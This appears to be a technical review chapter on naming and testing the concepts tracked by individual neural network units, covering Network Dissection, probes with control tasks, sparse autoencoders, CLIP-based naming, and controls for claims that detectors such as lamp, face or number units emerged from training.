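Suppose "water" and "river" each cover 200 pixels with no overlap, and a unit marks 100 pixels, including 30 on water and 30 on rivers. The unit's IoU with "water" is 30 / (100 + 200 − 30) = 0.11. Its IoU with "water OR river" is 60 / (100 + 400 − 60) = 0.14. If half of the water and river pixels are blue and the unit marks none of those, its IoU with "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is 60 / (100 + 200 − 60) = 0.25. Mu and Andreas found a unit with this last description.

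There are too many possible formulas to test them all. With 1,105 concepts and three ways of attaching each new one (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula with three concepts. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those. Beam search can miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a search that is guaranteed to find it.

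Mu and Andreas applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, trained on the Places scene categories. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes the shorter ones. But the formulas can correct a misleading name. Network Dissection labelled one unit a bullring detector, with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that included tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excluded football fields scored 0.17.

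The two researchers also read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic. This division depends on judgement. For example, they classed the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails, which have no label in Broden, although the three items in the formula seem unrelated.

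A unit with a clear description may be detecting a shortcut. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Some of its units followed simple word rules. One made the output "contradiction" more likely when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second. The better a formula described a unit, the less accurate this network was on the inputs that activated the unit (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene network, the correlation was +0.31.

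Like Network Dissection, the method describes only the top 0.5% of a unit's activity. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the activity into ranges and found a formula for each. This covers more of the unit's behaviour but requires several formulas per unit.

### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe has no hidden layer and predicts a concept label directly from a layer's activity $h$:

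$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities. Fong and Vedaldi use a probe of this kind, with two classes, to test whether an image contains a concept.

A probe learns from concept labels, which the original network never had. High accuracy could mean that the layer already separates the concept, or that the probe learned to do so from whatever information the layer contained. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language network that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had.

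For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" drew tag 17, every occurrence of "dog" had tag 17. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then calculated

$$\text{probe selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real task} - \text{accuracy on control task}$$

(This is unrelated to the selectivity index for single units.)

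A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it is flexible enough to learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

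The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may make it easier to identify the word and look up its usual tag.

A comparable control for lamps would give each scene category a random answer, so that, for example, all bedrooms count as "yes" and all kitchens as "no". A probe that learns these answers can recognise the scene category and memorise its answer. It could predict lamps the same way, since some kinds of room usually have them. This matters particularly for intermediate sub-tasks, because training has already encouraged the network to separate the final labels.

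*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always keeps one tag in the control, which makes the control more like a memory test than a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the probe alone explains success on random tags, since the network's representation may also help. A low selectivity score is therefore a reason to doubt that the layer encodes the concept, but it does not prove that the concept is absent.

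A probe's control should test for the shortcut the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying part of a language model's activity into another run will succeed. Copies from earlier in the model's written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the success labels among copies from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

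### Sparse autoencoders

Probes require someone to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without any concept labels. It is a small network that researchers train to reproduce a layer's activity $h$ from a list of features, of which only a few should be active for any input:

$$z_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b_0 + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $e_i$ contains the weights that calculate it, and $d_i$ is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The list usually has many more features than the layer has units. In the standard version, training minimises

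$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activities.

In the two-unit example, let the lamp direction be (1, 0), the dog direction (0, 1) and the bus direction (0.71, 0.71). The activity for a bus, (1, 1), has two perfect reconstructions. The lamp and dog features can each have activity 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or the bus feature can have activity 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty favours the bus feature, so training can separate three concepts that share two units. The penalty also favours the bus feature for a photograph with a lamp and a dog, because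 that photograph produces the same layer activity, which is the autoencoder's only input.

A "feature" in this sense is a direction, with a rule for when it is active, that helps to reconstruct the layer's activity from a small number of active directions. It need not match a human concept, and the network's answer may not depend on it, because the loss function does not include that answer. Changing λ or the number of features can change which features appear.

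Someone still has to name the features and score the names. Oikarinen and colleagues' tests of scoring measures cover any quantity calculated from an input, and treat a feature the same way as a unit. These features are often active very rarely, so it is especially important to score their names with a measure that works for rare concepts.

### Names from other networks

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced concept labels with a second network. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. CLIP-Dissect uses it in three steps:

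1. Run a collection of unlabelled images and a list of words through CLIP, and calculate how well each word fits each image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study, and record each unit's average activity on each image.
3. Name each unit after the word whose scores best match its activity.

The choice of matching rule in step 3 makes a large difference. The version that worked best is based on

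$$\text{score}(t, k) = \log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $B_k$ is the set of images that most activate unit $k$, and $t$ is a candidate word. (This λ is a separate setting from the one in the autoencoder.) The first term is high if the word fits those images. The second lowers the score of words that also fit the strongest images of other units, so that "photo" does not win every time. In practice, the rule uses only a unit's 100 strongest images. The method therefore compares words over a large collection of images but, like earlier methods, ignores most of the unit's range.

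CLIP-Dissect can only choose from its list, which usually contains 20,000 common English words. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, wanted phrases such as "patches of grass near animals". They showed people the 15 strongest images for each of about 20,000 units, with the active regions marked, and collected three descriptions per unit. They used these to train MILAN, which generates candidate descriptions for a new unit and ranks them by a similar formula. One learned model estimates how likely a person is to give that description for the marked regions, and another estimates how common the description is in general.

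When Hernandez and her co-authors tested MILAN on networks left out of its training, its descriptions were closer to human ones than Network Dissection's names were. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24 on an automatic measure of text similarity. MILAN also made strange mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. Hernandez's group call the comparison with human descriptions a sanity check and not direct evidence of reliability. The human descriptions, like MILAN's, were based on the 15 images that activated each unit most strongly, so agreement between them does not show that a description fits the rest of the unit's activity.

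Other researchers have adapted automatic naming to sound, in a method called Audio Network Dissection.

### Testing the names

One way to test automatic descriptions is to apply them to output units, whose correct names are known. For a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of output units correctly when it chose from the 1,000 ImageNet class names. With the same images and names but a simpler matching rule, cosine similarity, only 16% were correct. The 95% figure is encouraging for hidden units but not conclusive, because training pushes an output unit towards a concept with a name, and a hidden unit may have no such concept.

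Oikarinen and Weng also used CLIP-Dissect to name output units from a collection of images with no dogs or birds. It still gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units, and it identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A name can therefore refer to something that appears in none of the images used to choose it, so a hidden unit's name needs testing on images that do contain the concept.

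Human raters can also test a name, but most studies show them only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Raters can then accept a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for the imaginary pet unit. A third test uses the name to predict the unit's activity on many inputs, including ones that activate it weakly, and compares the predictions with the real activity.

The way researchers choose those inputs can undo the benefit. Oikarinen's group required a measure's score to fall for more than 90% of units to pass their deletion and doubling checks. Correlation passed easily on ordinary samples. Studies of language models often save money by taking half of the sample from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and half at random. With this sampling, correlation fell for only 60% of real units after the researchers doubled the labels, so a name that was too broad often scored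 no lower.

| Way of testing a name | Result of the sanity checks |
|---|---|
| Does the name fit the strongest inputs? | Fails: misses names that are too broad |
| Correlation on half strongest, half random inputs | Fails: often misses names that are too broad |
| Difference in average activity with and without the concept | Fails: often misses names that are too narrow |
| Share of all inputs where name and unit agree | Fails both checks, because most inputs have neither |
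| Correlation over representative inputs | Passes |
| IoU or F1 over representative inputs | Passes |

Tests that generate new pictures from a unit's name have a similar weakness. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) checks whether such pictures activate the unit. If a unit responds to all cats but is named "black cat", every generated picture will activate it, and the test will not reveal that the name is too narrow.

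In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked people to label images from across each unit's range of activity, and estimated the correlation between the labels and that activity. They compared five naming methods on 100 units from each of two ImageNet classifiers. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16 and the other three at about 0.12. Two of those three use large language models to write descriptions. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activity.

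Some of this poor result comes from the raters, who gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, that error rate produces about 130 false labels for each true one. The study corrected for these errors partly by using SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The winning method, Linear Explanations, had also used SigLIP to choose its names, and two of the study's authors had invented the method. Linear Explanations still came first when the researchers left SigLIP out of the correction, so its lead is probably real, but the order of the other methods changed. All five methods were limited to one simple description per unit, so a polysemantic unit would score badly with any of them.

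A unit's name may also depend on which images are in the collection. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) tests this by drawing 100 new samples from the same images, allowing repeats, and naming the unit again for each sample. It reports the smallest set of names that covers at least 95 of the 100 results. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable names than CLIP-Dissect, which sometimes chose abstract words such as "bibliographic".

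### The cost of a freer search

Yan and colleagues also calculated how far luck can inflate a match. If a search compares $|C|$ descriptions, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every measured score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For IoU on whole images, $n$ counts only the images where the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. With 500 such images and $\delta$ = 0.05, the margin is 0.06 for one description chosen in advance, 0.10 for Broden's 1,197 concepts and 0.16 for the 12 billion three-concept formulas. These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors are usually smaller. More images reduce them, and so does testing the chosen description on new ones.

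A free search also makes a match harder to interpret, and more data does not fix this. If one unit matches "lamp" closely, the network has gathered that information in one of its own variables. If a linear probe finds lamps, a later unit could extract the information with a weighted sum, though perhaps no unit does. If only a large non-linear probe finds them, the probe may be doing most of the computation needed to detect them. A flexible enough classifier could learn to find lamps from the photograph's pixels, before the network has calculated anything. The same problem affects causal analyses that allow unrestricted mappings between a network and a proposed procedure.

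Searching only single units can miss concepts, because the network doesn't have to keep each concept in a separate unit. In the two-unit example, this search would find no bus detector, although a unit in the next layer could detect buses by adding A and B.

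## Controls that a claim of emergence has to pass

A high score and a well-tested name support the claim that a unit tracks lamps. Researchers often want to add that the lamp detector emerged, meaning that training on the final label produced it without any labels for lamps. Even a perfect score can't establish this claim about the unit's history, and each alternative needs its own check. The unit's behaviour might come from labels that reveal lamps indirectly, or from the architecture alone. Any other direction in the layer might match lamps just as well. The match might also be luck, or the unit might follow a simpler cue that tends to accompany lamps.

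### Did the labels contain the sub-task?

Sometimes the training labels already specify the sub-task, so a detector for it is not evidence of emergence. For example, Nagamine and colleagues (2015) found units selective for phonetic features in a network trained to recognise phonemes.

Labels can also nearly determine the sub-task. Many speech recognisers learn to output letters or fragments of written words, and English spelling is a rough record of pronunciation, so training a network to output "b" comes close to training it to detect /b/. To check whether a unit follows the letter or the sound, a researcher can use words where the two disagree. A unit that is active for the first sound of both "cat" and "city" follows the letter, while one that is active for "city" and "sit" but not for "cat" follows the sound. The random word codes in EARSHOT avoid the problem because they contain no information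 about spelling.

Overlapping classes are easier to miss. ImageNet, for example, has separate labels for miniature, standard and giant schnauzers and many other dog breeds, so a unit that detects dogs in an ImageNet network only merges labels the network was trained on. A unit that detects dogs' heads is closer to a true sub-task, though training on breed labels still encourages the network to learn it.

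The labels responsible for a detector may also come from an earlier round of training. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's objects and fine-tuned it on scenes, continuing its training with new labels. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 (54%) still matched the same concept afterwards. Someone who examined only the finished network might credit the scene labels with detectors that the object labels had produced, though some of these might have appeared under scene training anyway. For their main comparisons, the researchers used scene networks trained from scratch, which rules out this explanation for the lamp and aeroplane units.

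Pretraining can influence a network indirectly, when the network uses features from another network that was pretrained. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, studied a model that learns to match photographs with spoken captions and never receives a transcript. Its image half starts from the features of ResNet-152, a pretrained image network. The model's phoneme information still can't come from phoneme labels, but a claim that it learned to recognise objects without object labels would be much harder to defend.

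### Does an untrained network have the same units?

The untrained control repeats the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights. Work on the sense of number shows why this control is needed. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network on ImageNet's object labels and then showed it 336 pictures, each containing 1 to 30 dots. In the last convolutional layer, they found 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) whose activity changed with the number of dots but not with the style of the picture. Each of these units responded most to a preferred number and less to numbers further away, much like neurons recorded in monkeys.

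(These studies count every position of a filter as a separate unit. The layer has 768 filters at 49 positions, which gives 37,632, so the counts are not comparable with those from Network Dissection.)

Number-selective units can appear without training, so finding them in a network trained on ImageNet, whose labels don't include the number of objects, doesn't show that training produced them. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the same architecture random weights, showed it the same kind of pictures, and found that 12.8% of the units passed the test for number selectivity, more than in the trained network. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, also found number-selective units in an untrained network. Their group's earlier conference abstract, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained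 deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), describes a different control, made by shuffling the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. Shuffling keeps the values that training produced but destroys their arrangement.

Kim and colleagues trace the tuning to sums of steadily rising and steadily falling responses. Suppose one unit has activities of 0, 3 and 4 for 1, 8 and 30 dots, and another has activities of 4, 3 and 0. A unit in the next layer that adds them gets 4, 6 and 4, so it responds most to eight dots. Random weights will produce many such sums. This may not fully explain the tuning in the trained network, because Nasr's group removed the units with steadily rising or falling responses and found about as many tuned units as before.

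Faces give a similar result. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, examined 100 AlexNets with random weights. In conv5, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to other images. The number stayed about the same when they varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the usual value. They also found units selective for other kinds of objects. A filter could be face-selective at one position but not at another, so it did not detect faces wherever they appeared.

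A unit can track something even in an untrained network. Baek and colleagues used face units from such a network to tell faces from other images, but training can't be said to have created those units. An anonymous reviewer of Zhang and Wu's NeurIPS paper raised a related doubt about neuroscience. If random networks produce tuning curves for number, similar curves in animals may have less to do with number than researchers assume.

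Training can also improve an ability already present in a weak form. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* compares a trained and an untrained AlexNet on photographs of real scenes and concludes that, for these images, how groups of units represent number does depend on training. It suggests that the trained network has learned to separate objects from their background, which pictures of dots hardly require. The control therefore has to use the same stimuli and score as the main claim.

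In speech, the gap between trained and untrained networks depends heavily on the measure. Chrupała and colleagues compared three trained models with random versions of the same models. Two were recurrent networks, which process a recording moment by moment and carry activity forward in time. One learned to match captions with pictures, and the other learned to transcribe speech. The third was a transformer, also trained to transcribe speech.

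They first trained a linear probe to name the phoneme at each moment from a layer's activity at that moment. For the transformer, the trained version did clearly better. For the recurrent networks, the random version came close to the trained one. A simplified recurrent layer shows why:

$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

The activity $h_t$ combines the current input $x_t$ with the layer's own activity a moment earlier. Even when $W$ and $U$ are random, the layer mixes the sound's features and adds some of what came just before, and both help a linear probe. A random transformer layer lacks this advantage because it mixes in every moment of the recording at once.

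The researchers then averaged a layer's activity over a whole utterance and trained probes to predict which phonemes occurred anywhere in it. This time, probes did much better on the trained recurrent networks than on the random ones, from the first recurrent layer onwards. The researchers found a similar result when they tested whether utterances with similar phoneme sequences also produce similar activity.

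Chrupała's group recommend such whole-utterance measures as a complement to the moment-by-moment probe, partly because they are more sensitive to training. But the group also explain that averaging over time pushes the activity of a random recurrent network towards zero, which removes most of the information. Some of the wider gap between trained and random networks therefore comes from the effect of averaging on the random network, so the gap does not measure how much the network learned from training. The study does show that a phoneme score means little without a score from an untrained network for comparison, and none of the earlier phoneme studies that the group reviewed had reported one.

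### Are single units special?

A layer's units are one set of axes for describing its activity, and any rotation of those axes keeps the same information. If random directions matched concepts as well as units do, there would be no reason to single out one unit as the lamp detector.

Bau and colleagues tested this on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They collected the activations of its 256 units into a vector $f(x)$, multiplied it by a random rotation $Q$, and ran Network Dissection on the result, $r = Qf(x)$. Each rotated "unit" is a weighted sum of all 256 original ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. When they rotated the axes gradually, the number decreased as the rotation grew.

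The rotation costs the network nothing, because later layers can undo it. Suppose a layer has two units, with activities 3 and 1, and a unit in the next layer gives them weights of 2 and −1. Its total is (2 × 3) − (1 × 1) = 5. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces the activities with

$$r_1 = 0.707 \times (3 - 1) = 1.414, \qquad r_2 = 0.707 \times (3 + 1) = 2.828$$

If the weights rotate in the same way, they become 0.707 × (2 + 1) = 2.121 and 0.707 × (2 − 1) = 0.707. The total is (2.121 × 1.414) + (0.707 × 2.828), which is still 5. In general, write $g$ for everything that the network does after the layer. A rotation has the property that $Q^T Q$ is the identity, so a new network that starts by applying $Q^T$ gives exactly the old answers:

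$$g'(r) = g(Q^T r) = g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activity. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained its top layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activity and 51.7% with a random rotation of it. They repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on networks trained on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

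Two networks can therefore compute the same function while one has five times as many concept detectors as the other. Accuracy is thus not evidence that a network has single-unit detectors, and a network without them may still have the information. The detectors that do appear are more interesting because the task did not require training to align concepts with units. One plausible cause of this alignment is the non-linear function, which is applied to each unit separately and so treats the units' axes differently from other directions.

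Training choices can weaken the alignment. Bau's group trained a version of the network with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity to a standard average and spread. Its accuracy was 50.5%, close to the ordinary version's 50.0%, but it had noticeably fewer detectors. They suspect the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though. The experiment supports naming individual units over arbitrary mixtures of units, but not over the combinations that Fong and Vedaldi fitted to particular concepts.

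The choice of score matters here too. In the longer account of the experiment, the images that most activated the best "head" detector among the rotated directions looked very consistent, but its IoU over the whole data set was lower than that of the best single unit. A researcher who looked only at top images could easily conclude that rotation doesn't make detectors worse, which may be why earlier work found no difference between units and random combinations.

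### Could the match be luck?

Suppose a researcher tests 256 units against 1,000 concepts, and a unit with no connection to a concept has a 0.1% chance of passing the test. The expected number of false matches is

$$256 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 256$$

Testing 256 units against 1,000 concepts each, with a 0.1% false-positive rate per test, would produce an average of one chance match per unit. If the tests are independent, each unit has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, of matching at least one concept by luck, so about 162 of the 256 units would be labeled as detectors even if none were.

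Testing on held-out data removes most of these false matches. The researcher picks one concept for each of the 162 units, then tests only those pairs on photographs not used in the search. Each false match again has a 0.1% chance of passing, so the expected number that pass is 0.16. The researcher can instead use a stricter test from the start. Keeping the expected number of false matches in 256,000 comparisons to 0.05 requires a chance rate of about 0.00002% per comparison, which usually takes far more data.

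The face units pass this check. Baek and colleagues selected units using a threshold of p < 0.001 and did not correct for the number of units, so chance alone would give about 43 face units among 43,264, but they found 250 on average. They then tested these units on four sets of faces not used in the selection, including faces from other laboratories' studies and computer-generated ones, and the units responded significantly more strongly to faces in every case.

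The number units are harder to judge. Zhang and Wu argue that they are an artefact of small samples, since Nasr's group tested tens of thousands of units with only seven pictures for each combination of number and style. When Zhang and Wu used 20 pictures per combination, the share of number units in the trained network fell from 9.6% to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. The share in the untrained network also shrank.

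A small sample doesn't by itself produce more false matches. Nasr and colleagues counted a unit as a number detector only if the effect of number had a p-value below 0.01. If no unit responded to number and the test's assumptions held, about 1% of units would still pass at any sample size. That is about 376 units, a tenth of what they found.

The other half of the criterion explains the fall better. To count as number-selective, a unit also had to show no significant effect of picture style, alone or in combination with number. With more pictures, smaller effects become significant, so a unit that responds strongly to number and very slightly to dot size can pass with seven pictures per combination and fail with 80. The fall to zero therefore shows that none of the units completely ignored picture style, which still damages the claim that they detect number in the abstract, but it does not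 show that their responses to number were luck.

Units can meet the strict criterion. When Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to count dots, 68.4% of its units passed, and about 60% still passed with 100 pictures per combination.

### Does a simpler cue explain the response?

Testing on new data can't expose a cue that always accompanies the concept. If every lamp photograph in both the original and new collections has a yellowish glow, a unit that responds to the glow will pass as a lamp detector in both. The researcher has to vary the cue and the concept separately to tell which one the unit responds to.

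Number shows how hard this can be, since more dots usually means more ink. Nasr's group used three kinds of picture, each of which removes some cues and leaves others:

| Style of picture | Stays the same as the number grows | Still changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dots | Average dot size | Total area of the dots |
| Equal area and density | Total area and density | Size of each dot |
| Equal outline, mixed shapes | Outline around all the items | Density |

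In the second style, 30 dots together cover the same area as a single dot, so each has only about 18% of its radius. No style removes every cue, so a unit has to respond to number in the same way across all three. Nasr and colleagues took the lack of a significant difference between styles as evidence of this, but with seven pictures a real difference can easily go unnoticed. A better report would give the size of both effects, for example as the shares of the variation in a unit's activity explained by number and by style.

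Even good controls cover only the range of stimuli they include. Zhang and Wu's counting network was correct on 95.6% of new pictures like those it had trained on. When they let dot size vary by 50% more, its accuracy fell to 64.2%, though it remained high for up to four dots.

Baek and colleagues matched their object photographs across categories in brightness, contrast, and the size and position of the object. They also cut faces into small patches and rearranged the patches, and made distorted versions that kept a face's texture but lost its layout. The face units responded much less to both. A unit that only detected eyes or skin texture should have responded to the altered images too, so the arrangement of the face seems to matter.

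Other units remain ambiguous. In the scene network that Bau's group studied, Network Dissection matched a unit to a chequered texture where people had written "windows". Testing the unit on images of a chessboard and a single-pane window would help to decide between the two labels. Zhou and colleagues found that, during training, one unit matched "road" before it matched "car", and another matched "road" before "airplane". These units may have become good detectors of cars and aeroplanes, but photographs of cars on grass would test whether the background still contributes. During fine-tuning from ImageNet to scenes, a unit that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls, so "white" may have been the better label throughout.

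In sound, the obvious cue is loudness, and one study of a music network controls for it as well as for the lack of training. Sometimes a researcher can't hold a cue constant and has to allow for it statistically. In the model that matches photographs with spoken captions, similar pictures tend to have similar captions, so a layer that encodes only what is in the picture could appear to encode phonemes. Chrupała and colleagues predicted how similar two captions' phoneme sequences were, first from the similarity of the pictures and then from the pictures and the layer's activity together. They calculated

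$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{e_{\text{pictures}} - e_{\text{pictures and activity}}}{e_{\text{pictures}}}$$

where each $e$ is the squared error of a prediction. If the error falls from 100 to 80 when the activity is added, the value is 0.2. In the upper recurrent layers, the activity still improved the prediction substantially, so the pictures don't fully explain the match. A correction of this kind only works for cues that someone has thought to measure.

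### A checklist

| Check | What to report | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All labels used in training and pretraining, and the unit's response where label and sub-task disagree | The unit may only follow a label |
| Untrained control | The same score on the same stimuli for several sets of random weights | The unit may track the concept, but training did not create it |
| Rotation | The number of detectors after random rotations of the layer | The layer may hold the information, but single units are no better a place to look than other directions |
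| Search | How many units and concepts were compared, and the score on new data | The match may be luck |
| Simpler cues | Responses to the cue without the concept, and to the concept without the cue | The unit should be named after the cue |

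## Evidence from image networks: objects, parts and letters

The lamp units belong to a scene classifier that learned 205 scene categories from 2.4 million photographs, without object labels. It classified 50.0% of new photographs correctly. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a network of the same architecture that learned 1,000 object labels from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Both networks started from random weights. The 2014 paper did not include an untrained network, so its comparison shows how the effects of scene labels and object labels differ, but not how much the architecture contributes by itself.

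### Objects in a scene classifier

Most of the counts concern pool5, a layer that shrinks the activation maps of conv5 from 13 by 13 to 6 by 6. People named a theme for the images that activated each unit most strongly, and by these themes 141 of the layer's 256 units detected objects. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Units for the same object differed from each other; the people units, for example, differed in the size of the figures or in what the people were doing. The 115 units that did not detect objects may have learned incompletely, or they may respond to textures and parts that also help to identify a scene; Zhou's group did not rule out either explanation.

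A network could learn to detect the most common objects, or the ones that best distinguish scenes. To compare these explanations, the researchers used 8,220 photographs from the SUN database, which cover the same 205 scene categories and have outlines around their objects. They counted how often each kind of object appeared, measured how well it distinguished the scene categories, and counted the categories for which it was the most informative object.

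The number of pool5 units per object had a correlation of 0.54 with the object's frequency and 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object, which correspond to 29% and 71% of the variation. The two measures overlap, because an object that almost never appears can't help identify many scenes. Still, the difference favours the second explanation, which is also what we would expect from the training procedure. A wall detector would respond in nearly every indoor photograph, so it would do little to reduce errors in telling kitchens from bedrooms.

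The classifier's answers also depend on informative objects. The object-deletion test left the bed in 87% of bedrooms, but the wall in only 28% and the window in 21%. It left bookcases in 96% of bookstores, paintings in 81% of art galleries and carousels in 75% of amusement parks. Size alone is unlikely to explain this, since walls are also large. These figures describe the input regions the classifier depends on, not individual units.

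In a different experiment, the researchers took the photographs that activated a unit most strongly, covered a square 11 pixels wide at about 5,000 positions in each, and measured how much each cover changed the unit's activity. A pool5 unit can draw on a region 195 pixels across, but the region that affected its activity was about 72 pixels across on average. This makes it harder to explain the lamp units as responses to the whole room.

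### From colours to objects, layer by layer

In the longer account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues sort the scene classifier's units by layer and by the type of description that people had written for them:

| Layer | Units | With a valid description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
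| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

From the first layer to the last, the share of colour units falls from 38% to 5%, while the share of object units rises from 2% to 45%. The later count has 114 object units, compared with 141 in the 2014 paper, possibly because the later count kept only descriptions that raters accepted.

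The two object units in conv1 are a reason to be careful about naming units from their strongest images. A filter in that layer covers 11 by 11 pixels, too few to show most objects. Even the descriptions people wrote for these two units received only 50% of the raters' votes.

Network Dissection's own labels gave the same order, with mostly colours and textures in the first two layers and more objects and parts in conv5. Object and scene detectors were also more common in the higher layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The researchers followed one scene-trained AlexNet through training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 photographs each, or roughly one pass through the training set. The researchers saw no sign that conv5 units detected textures before becoming object detectors.

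### What changes with the training labels

The object-trained and scene-trained networks of 2014 responded to similar pictures in their early layers and to different ones in their later layers. Zhou's group showed both networks about 200,000 photographs, half of objects (from ImageNet) and half of scenes, and picked the 100 that most activated each layer. In pool2, an early layer, 55 of the object-trained network's top 100 were object photographs, compared with 47 of the scene-trained network's. In fc7, the last hidden layer, the figures were 78 and 24.

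Bau and colleagues compared many more networks by counting the distinct concepts for which the last convolutional layer had a detector, so ten bus units counted as one concept. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, probably because object detectors are more useful for classifying scenes. Part detectors should be more useful for classifying objects. The 2014 comparison is consistent with this, since the ImageNet twin had more part units, with a peak around conv4, and fewer units for whole objects.

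Among architectures, ResNet-152 had the most distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Depth alone may not explain this order, because the layers also differ in width: the last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152 and 256 in AlexNet. When the researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and widened conv5 to 768 units, the number of distinct concepts rose clearly, while accuracy changed by about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added little. VGG-16 had the most distinct concepts relative to the size of the layer.

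Self-supervised training needs no human labels, because the data supply the target. A network can learn, for example, to restore the colours of a grey photograph or to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame. Networks trained this way had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. Some object and part detectors did appear in a network that learned to solve picture puzzles and in the sound-prediction network, where recognising people and cars would help. The colour-restoring network, whose input has no colour, had almost no colour detectors.

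Bau's group suggest that units come to represent the concepts a task requires. The pattern fits, but nobody had independently measured which concepts each task requires, so "textures are enough for this task" remains a guess made after seeing the result. A ResNet-18 trained to caption photographs had many object detectors, but captions usually name the objects in a picture, so the training target already contained the sub-task.

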